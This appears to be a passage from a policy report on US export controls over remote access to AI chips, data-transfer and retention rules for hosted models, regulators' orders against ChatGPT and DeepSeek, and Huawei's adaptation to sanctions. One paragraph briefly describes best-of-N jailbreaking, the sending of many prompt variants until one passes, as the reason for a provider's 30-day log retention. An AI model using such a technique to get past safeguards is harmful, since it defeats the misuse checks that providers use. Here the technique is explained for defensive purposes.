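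BIS's older advice on cloud services, which also covered the sale of computing capacity, did not prohibit renting chips remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips that they could not lawfully buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that they could even rent chips in data centres inside the United States.

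#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to control where chips are located. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The first tier contained the United States and 18 close allies, and the third contained the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The second contained all other countries, including Singapore and Yemen.

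Buyers in the first tier had almost unrestricted access to chips. The rule capped how much computing power each second-tier country could import and required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). To build in a second-tier country, a cloud company could apply for a special authorisation, which required it to give BIS a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in its data centres and supply chains. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains the reasoning behind these restrictions. Cloud companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and every new site abroad creates another opportunity to divert chips.

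The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which only the largest training runs had approached at the time. It took what the Carnegie Endowment calls limited steps on remote use.

BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, after protests from the chip industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule, but it left the text in place for 18 months. Parts of the rule restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster note that companies were unsure whether those parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed most of the text.

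#### Two half-steps in 2026

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. Under the new licences, a buyer must identify and document the people who will use the chips and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using them remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute doubts that anyone can verify this inside China, where a buyer can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company. The condition on remote use also applies only to companies that apply for a licence.

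Congress was considering a broader power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate passed neither that bill nor an earlier version from 2024. The administration then acted without a new statute.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once and the public can comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's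 official term for artificial intelligence, under a recent executive order.)

Under the rule's main provision, a supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country, so a site in Norway or Japan can fall under the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries. BIS will review applications case by case.

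Three features make this provision wider than it first looks:

- *Knowledge.* In export law, a supplier that is aware of a high probability "knows", so it can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects chip sellers and data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership.
- *Indirect access.* A Japanese reseller that rents chips and passes the capacity on to a Chinese developer does not break the chain.
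- *No minimum US content.* Export law usually ignores a small share of American parts in a foreign product. Morrison Foerster explain that this allowance does not apply here. A Taiwanese manufacturer that builds Nvidia chips into its own servers cannot argue that the chips are only a small part of the machine.

#### Changes of use and existing customers

A data centre might buy chips to serve a Japanese bank and two years later rent them to a Chinese laboratory. The chips don't cross a border, but the November rule treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", and whoever makes it needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale.

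The rule thus controls remote use without declaring it an export. It regulates the delivery of the chip or its change of use, and the customer's log-in is only the reason for doing so. Wiley's lawyers accordingly find that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not overturn it entirely. The approach leaves a large gap, because chips that an American company buys and installs in Virginia are never exported or transferred within a foreign country, whoever rents them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) observe in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

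Data centres that were already serving such customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder to get their next chips, but it does not threaten to close them. The mild wording may reflect a legal weakness, because it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that needs a licence if neither the tenant nor the use has changed. Morrison Foerster call what the rule says about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Even so, an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years cannot easily ignore the warning.

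The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose video and shopping services rely on recommendations. But the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running as well as who the tenant is.

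### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. To calculate it, take the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bits per operation

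A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. If a chip can work at several lengths, its highest score counts.

Nvidia rates its H100, a chip from 2022, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives 15,832 TPP per chip, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. H100s usually come eight to a server, so that is 95 servers. Far fewer of the newer chips are needed, as the table shows using Nvidia's published speeds.

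| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks are enough to reach the threshold. This supports the view in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

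BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but 758 H100s are far too few to train one. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for training, they would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But they could serve a large existing model to many users, or adapt one to a special purpose. BIS also mentions running models among its concerns, and a threshold this low makes more sense for that than for training.

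The rule might apply to providers of hosted models, because it covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. That could include the computing power a data centre abroad uses to answer a Chinese-owned customer's requests to a model. Few customers would use as much computing power as 758 H100s provide, but the largest might.

#### Linked sites

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to the same Chinese customer at each of three sites. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they supply 14.2 million. The operator then needs a licence for new chips if the sites are linked, but apparently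 not if they run separately.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider serving Chinese-headquartered customers from separate facilities. Operators also have to decide whether to add together the computing power they provide to different Chinese customers. Adding it together is the cautious choice, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others.

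### Five countries and an American exemption

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule again depends on where the chips are. Sending advanced chips to any of these countries, or transferring them within one, now requires a licence because Lutnick found a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there would divert them elsewhere. He can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

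Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian university that wants chips for its own researchers must therefore apply for a US licence, while an American cloud company can build a data centre nearby without one. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers, so the American company's chips do need a licence if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP in Johor to a Chinese developer.

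The new rule names far fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule and sets no caps, but it replaces published quotas with case-by-case decisions. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government said local data centres must comply. It puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

### What Chinese companies rented before the rule

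Chinese developers were the main customers for rented AI chips in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero explains that they needed the newest American chips to compete with American laboratories, and foreign data centres could offer what they could not buy at home. The Carnegie Endowment described investments of more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of which would serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state had also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

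Introl, a company that installs AI data centres, describes two large contracts in *Remote Access Security Act*. INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 through Datasection, a Japanese provider. If all of these chips were B200s, INF Tech's contract would be about seven times the new threshold and Tencent's about 45 times.

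It is harder to say how much of China's total computing power this represented. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably make up almost half of it. Remote use was legal until November, but smuggling was already illegal, so the rule's new restrictions affect only part of that half. Nanos and colleagues repeat SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, but that estimate covers chips that physically moved there, not chips used remotely.

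Demand was still growing when the rule arrived. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can find computing power to spend it on.

### What has changed since

Banks and suppliers reacted first, months before the deadline for existing services. A lender to a data centre expects to be repaid from years of rent. If the main tenant is Chinese, that income now depends on a licence that BIS may refuse. The chips are also worse collateral now, because selling them locally in the five named countries also requires a licence unless the buyer is American.

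Some of the slowdown began before the rule. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that bankers estimated about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. Lenders were then reacting to an American smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*), and the projects that relied on Chinese demand were most at risk.

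After the rule took effect, Bloomberg identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion in total, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The loans were for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, adds that nobody had reported a cancelled deal by late November. By 4 December, lenders were increasingly asking borrowers in the region to prove that they held US export licences before drawing money to buy chips, according to *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026).

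Suppliers became cautious too. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also cite reports that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not fill existing server orders, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

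The largest figure cited is $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis produced this count itself, and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) takes it from the article by Nanos and colleagues. The total includes delayed contracts, which may resume once BIS grants a licence. It may also cover some of the same projects as Bloomberg's loans, so adding the two totals could count those projects twice. The article's other large sum, about $11 billion, comes from trade statistics and mostly concerns suspected chip shipments into China.

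#### Training at home, inference abroad

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and run their finished models overseas. Three weeks is too short to test this forecast, but there is a technical reason for it. The thousands of chips that train one model must constantly exchange results, so they need to be in one place or on very fast links, which would make them one data centre under the rule. Inference is easier to divide because each request is a separate job. A provider can serve users in Jakarta from one small site and users in Bangkok from another.

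A provider normally balances its inference workload between sites, so that a busy site can pass requests to an idle one. Under the rule, this is one of the signs that sites are linked. A Chinese company that divided its inference to keep every foreign site below 758 H100s would therefore need to give up some of that flexibility and keep spare chips at each site. To train its models in China, it would also need enough chips there, either Chinese or American under licence.

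### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, and it makes little sense to forbid a purchase but allow a seven-year rental of the same machines, since a developer can train the same model either way. The agency fears that such models could help China's armed forces and intelligence services design weapons, run cyberattacks and spread disinformation. The argument about consistency is strong, but the one about danger is weaker for small deployments, because the rule applies to any Chinese-headquartered company above the threshold, whatever its business, with an exemption only for recommender systems.

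Critics argued well before November that controls on remote access move demand for computing instead of removing it. Gear Live, a technology site, summarised the case in August, saying that customers whom American clouds turn away will go to Huawei Cloud or Alibaba Cloud. It cited the writer Charles Mok, who worries about legitimate customers in third countries. The rule on Chinese customers largely avoids that problem, because an Indonesian bank without a Chinese parent can rent as much computing as it likes. The licence requirement for the five countries does not, because an Indonesian cloud company that waits months for American chips has a reason to look at Chinese ones, and its customers may follow.

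Chip and cloud companies can make more specific complaints in the comment period. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues to raise with BIS. A higher threshold would exempt small inference services and concentrate the licensing work on sites big enough for serious training. It would also let a Chinese company rent more capacity at each of many separate sites, so the level BIS chooses depends on whether it worries more about training or inference.

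Enforcement is also difficult. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has found that policing physical exports alone strains BIS's resources, and Gear Live points out that monitoring who logs in to foreign data centres is a much larger job. The November rule makes chip sellers and data centres check their customers, and those that get it wrong risk losing future chips. Lenders also ask for licences before they release money, but they can check only the tenant named in the loan documents, not who logs in once the servers are running.

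## Restrictions on data flows and on hosting a model in a country

People may send a hosted model personal data, such as a patient's symptoms, a client's tax return or an employee's home address. So a government with no power over the model or the chips can still stop a service by forbidding the provider to handle its residents' data.

### Residency, localisation, transfer and legal control

A cloud operator that promises to keep European data in Europe is making a narrower promise than many customers assume. Four ideas are easy to confuse:

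- *Data residency* is the place where data is stored, often because a contract names it.
- *Data localisation* is a legal duty to keep data in a country. China imposes one on operators of critical infrastructure.
- A *transfer restriction* is a condition on sending data abroad, such as an approved contract or an official permit.
- *Legal control* is the power to make someone hand data over, wherever it is.

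Suppose a hospital in Munich uses a model in a Frankfurt data centre that belongs to an American company, and the contract requires all prompts and answers to stay in Frankfurt. The hospital's data has European residency. This arrangement would also meet a European localisation duty if one applied, though the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains none.

Transfer restrictions are harder to satisfy, because regulators treat remote access from another country as a transfer. The operator's European subsidiary could keep its logs on a server in Frankfurt and still break the rules by letting engineers at the American parent open them. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. The authority gave the company six months to comply or stop the transfers.

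An American provider that hosts a model in Frankfurt is still subject to American law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, it must obey a valid warrant for data it controls, even if the server is abroad. Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data this way, though he said it had never happened. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order is not sufficient reason to send data abroad, so the provider could face conflicting duties.

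China has a similar power. Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with the government, although JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) notes that there is no documented case of Beijing forcing a company to hand over user data.

A bank that sends customer records to a foreign API is exposed every day to disclosure rules it cannot control or audit, while losing access to the API is rare. Okhodjaev argues that the debate about losing access distracts from this exposure.

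### How data rules change a deployment

Providers usually respond with regional inference, putting a copy of the weights in each region and answering local requests there. This costs money because regions can no longer share their load. Copying weights abroad is also an export, so a provider that does it to satisfy data law gives export officials more control over the model. Regional inference would not have helped in June 2026, since the American order covered every destination.

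A small change in settings can undo a company's effort to keep inference in one region. According to *Data retention*, AWS's documentation for its Bedrock model-hosting service, a customer's retention setting applies only in the region where it was set. If the customer lets Bedrock share requests between regions, Bedrock stores any text it retains in the region that handled the request. A company that turns on sharing to shorten its queues may therefore have logs stored in a country it did not choose.

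Logs need as much attention as the model. Providers like to pool them because abuse and software faults are easier to spot in one large collection. A strict transfer rule can require a separate store for each region, with its own monitoring system and staff. If only engineers in Europe may open European logs, the provider needs enough engineers there to cover nights and holidays.

Customers can also hold the encryption keys to their stored data, so that the provider cannot read it without those keys. But an ordinary model can only process unencrypted text, so each request is still exposed in the server's memory while the model works on it. Okhodjaev suggests using local software to remove names and unnecessary details from a request before it goes to the provider. This reduces what a foreign government could obtain, but it works better for credit scoring than for a legal letter in which the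 names matter.

A user who agrees to have a conversation processed for an answer has not necessarily agreed to its use in training, so regulators look for a clear notice, a legal basis and a way to refuse. A provider that serves many countries may have to track which conversations it can use for which purpose.

### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Many banks, hospitals and law firms had contracts for "zero data retention", under which a provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as the model has finished. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required 30 days' retention on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. The earlier terms still applied to older models.

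Anthropic's reason was safety. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its explanation to customers, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A system that checks each prompt and then deletes it cannot link these variations to each other, nor can it link the parts of an espionage campaign spread across many sessions. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but approved reviewers can open a conversation that an automated system has flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

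The 30-day retention rule conflicted mostly with duties stricter than the GDPR, such as a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, and with promises that customers had made to their own clients. A company that lets one more supplier hold its data may have to notify all those clients and rewrite their contracts. The rule did not obviously break the GDPR itself, which allows a company to keep personal data for as long as a legitimate purpose requires, and keeping data for 30 days to detect cyberattacks is easy to defend.

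Bedrock customers whose accounts were set to zero retention got an error when they called Fable 5. To use the model, they had to let Amazon keep their text for up to 30 days and let Amazon's staff, not Anthropic's, review it. AWS promises that the text stays within "the AWS boundary". That boundary is defined by Amazon's systems rather than national borders, so a European customer would still need to ask where the reviewers work.

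Anthropic changed its policy in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies, including large American banks. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

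Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models released as late as November, still gives 30 days as the default data retention period. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention for their own internal applications, until the new system is ready for them. The headline of *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) therefore overstates the change.

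The new design works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know and is best placed to act. It is weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, since the alert then goes to the culprit. Anthropic keeps some protection against this because its real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer that abuses it.

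### The orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Privacy regulators interrupted chatbot services three years before the Commerce Department did. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, drew the widest response after it released its R1 model in January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces most of the cases below.

| Authority, service and date | Legal basis | What the provider changed | Interruption |
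|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | GDPR order to stop processing Italian users' data | Clearer privacy notices; a way to opt out of training | About four weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 30 January 2025 | The same GDPR power | Took its app out of Italian stores; later added European privacy terms and a representative in the EU | Ban still in force a year later |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 15 February 2025 | Inquiry under the Personal Information Protection Act; DeepSeek suspended downloads at the regulator's request | Korean privacy policy, training opt-out, age check, limits on transfers | 72 days for new downloads; none for existing users |
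| Berlin, DeepSeek, 27 June 2025 | GDPR transfer rules; notices to Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act | Nothing that satisfied the regulator | None |
| United States, DeepSeek, 24 July 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Not applicable: the order binds agencies | Federal civilian agencies only |

In 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order did not require OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Garante had objected to poor information for users, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, inaccurate answers and weak age checks. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the company's early practices, and OpenAI appealed.

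DeepSeek handled the same regulator very differently. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to it. But its website still worked in Italy, as did the app for people who had already registered, and the Garante imposed the ban on 30 January, two days after its first question.

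DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's regulator, which found that the company had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included the full text of prompts, which went to a company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the service, but the regulator saw no need to send the prompts themselves. DeepSeek stopped transferring prompts on 10 April. The regulator told it to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and to delete the prompts it had already transferred, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April.

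Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to market incentives. The form of the Korean measures may also have helped, since the regulator did not cut off existing users and gave DeepSeek a list of changes that would end the suspension. In Italy, by contrast, DeepSeek had begun by denying that the law applied.

#### Berlin's attempt to use the app stores

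The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring Germans' data to China, a country whose data protections the EU has not recognised as adequate. After DeepSeek failed to act on a request of 6 May, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The companies had to review the notice but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app, and both kept it. Press reports wrongly described the notice as an order.

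Christakis also doubts the legal theory. Under the European regulators' own guidelines, there is no "transfer" when a company outside the EU collects data directly from users inside it. A transfer needs a sender covered by the GDPR and a separate recipient abroad, and a German who types into DeepSeek's app is not such a sender. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the security rules the Garante relied on. Oddly, this means a company with a European office can face transfer rules that a company without one avoids.

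#### Bans on official use

Governments can act fastest when restricting what their own staff use. The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek's website on 28 January 2025, after employees had been using the chatbot for about two days. Australia and Taiwan banned it from government use in February, and the Czech Republic followed in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the US Navy later described its January 2025 warning as a reminder of existing limits on public AI tools, including US products such as ChatGPT.

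The American order of 2026 goes further than these. It required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them at once or seek an exception within 60 days. The public learned of it only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, based on the signed copy in the Federal Register. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives 26 June, but TechSpot, citing the Associated Press, also puts it in late July. The 60 days from 24 July ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared. A software company that sells to agencies may have had no chance to help its customers ask for an exception.

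The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". DeepSeek's weights are open, so an American company can run them on a server in the United States without sending data to China. The order's main justification, that Chinese authorities could obtain data from servers in China, does not apply to such a product. The Department of Homeland Security gives a second reason, that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws. Keeping the data in the United States does not address this concern, which is about who made the software.

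### European, American and Chinese rules on data leaving the country

General data rules usually take months or years to write, but many give courts or officials powers they can use within a day.

#### From the EU to the United States

European personal data can go to an American company that has certified that it follows the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission decided in July 2023 that companies in the framework protect data adequately. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged that decision, and the EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025. The court judged the framework by the facts of 2023, so it did not consider that President Trump had since removed three members of the board that oversees American surveillance, which left the board unable to make formal decisions. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both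 earlier EU-US data transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020.

A ruling against the framework could take effect the day it is delivered, with no grace period, as the 2020 judgment did. Few services would stop that day, because companies can rely instead on standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, which many have already signed. Companies would then have to show that American surveillance law does not undermine the protections in those clauses, and regulators could take months to examine that.

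A national regulator can move just as fast against a single provider, as Italy did against OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. But neither company had an office in the EU at the time. A provider with its main European office in Dublin deals mainly with the Irish regulator, and other national regulators can act alone only in urgent cases, for up to three months and on their own territory. OpenAI has since made an Irish company responsible for European users' data, which makes another sudden Italian ban on it less likely.

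#### From the United States to China

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025, more than a year after the executive order that called for it. It restricts deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' data. The rule covers human genomes from more than 100 people, health or financial records on more than 10,000, and common identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers, for more than 100,000. It still applies if the names are removed or the records are encrypted.

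A hospital chain in Texas might want a Chinese company's hosted model to summarise 12,000 patients' records. This would be a vendor agreement, which the rule allows only if the chain meets federal security requirements designed to keep the Chinese company from reading usable data. The model needs readable records to summarise them, so the deal is close to impossible. The chain could instead run an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers. An American AI provider has a similar problem if an engineer in Shanghai can open logs that contain this much patient data.

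Introducing the rule overnight would have disrupted thousands of ordinary contracts. But the Attorney General can add a named company or person to those the rule covers, and American businesses must then apply the restrictions to that party.

#### Out of China and into the Chinese market

China combines localisation with transfer restrictions. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal data in China. Other companies need a government security assessment to export "important data", the non-sensitive personal data of more than a million people in a year, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. Smaller exports may need only a standard contract or a certificate, and these companies need neither if they export the non-sensitive data of fewer than 100,000 people. An assessment is supposed to take 45 working days once officials accept the application, so a company cannot count on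 quick permission.

A separate set of rules, in force since August 2023, governs generative AI services for the Chinese public but exempts research and internal tools. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government before launch. Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming*, counts 346 services that had filed by April 2025, and argues that companies can plan for the review because its requirements are public. He notes that Baidu released its chatbot 16 days after the rules took effect. This example makes the process look slightly faster than it is, because Beijing had published a draft in April 2023, giving Baidu months to prepare.

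The filing process is slow and predictable, but officials can quickly and unpredictably suspend a domestic service for serious violations or have a foreign one blocked for breaking the rules. Hogue-Spears reports that in mid-2026 China's commerce ministry also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Such a restriction could cut off foreign users of the companies' hosted models within hours, but not those who had already downloaded open weights.

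## How blacklisted companies have adapted

Unlike shutdown orders and data rules, which interrupt a service, the Entity List cuts a company off from its suppliers, usually for years, because BIS by default refuses licences to supply most listed Chinese companies. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added 140 a year on average, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), and the list now holds more than a thousand.

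A listed company that wants to stay within the law has to adapt, which means changing what it buys, builds or sells. (Getting the same chips through a front company is evasion.) Companies adapt in five main ways, and most combine several:

- *Stockpiling before a rule takes effect.* This buys time, but parts run out or go out of date.
- *Buying weaker parts that are still allowed.* In November 2020 Qualcomm got a US licence to sell Huawei chips for 4G phones, though not for 5G. BIS revoked the licence in May 2024.
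- *Changing suppliers.* A Chinese or European company can replace an American one if US law does not cover its product.
- *Designing in-house.* The company replaces a part it used to buy with its own design, but it still needs a factory to make it.
- *Getting more from less computing.* Engineers rewrite software so that fewer or slower chips can do the same work.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad, an option that the rule of 19 November 2026 now limits.

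### Huawei

BIS blacklisted the phone and telecoms equipment maker Huawei in May 2019. Google could no longer provide its services to Huawei, so Huawei developed its own operating system (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, *Technological Decoupling?*, 2024).

Foreign factories could make chips to Huawei's designs for another year. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips, with 120 days' grace for chips already in production. Huawei had prepared by building up its inventories, which grew from 96.5 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167.4 billion (about $24 billion) a year later, according to its annual report.

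The stockpile only delayed the damage. Revenue peaked at 891 billion yuan in 2020 and fell by 29 per cent the next year, partly because Huawei had sold its Honor phone business. In August 2023 the company returned to high-end phones with a processor it had designed itself. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which is also on the Entity List, made the processor. Revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024.

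Huawei spent heavily on research both before and after it was blacklisted. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, report that its research budget rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. The budget had grown faster before the listing, by about 19 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018 against about 12 per cent a year afterwards, so the listing does not obviously explain the increase. Research spending rose more sharply as a share of revenue, from about 14 per cent in 2018 to 25 per cent in 2022.

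### How far Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's

Huawei announced its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, before it was blacklisted. Ascend is now the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Huawei shipped about 507,000 of the chips in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports the company's forecast for 2026 AI chip sales.

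Estimates of Huawei's output are easy to misread because some count chips and others count dies, the pieces of silicon inside them. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies, including stock. The main Ascend chips contain two computing dies each, so that would be enough for only about 800,000 chips. Either Huawei has since raised its plans or some reports confuse the two units.

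Memory limits production more than computing dies do. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the computing dies, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei works around the shortage:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
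| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Remaining Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the 950PR to work around slow memory. A model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires fetching its weights from memory repeatedly. Slow memory matters less when reading the prompt, so Huawei built the 950PR for that stage and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

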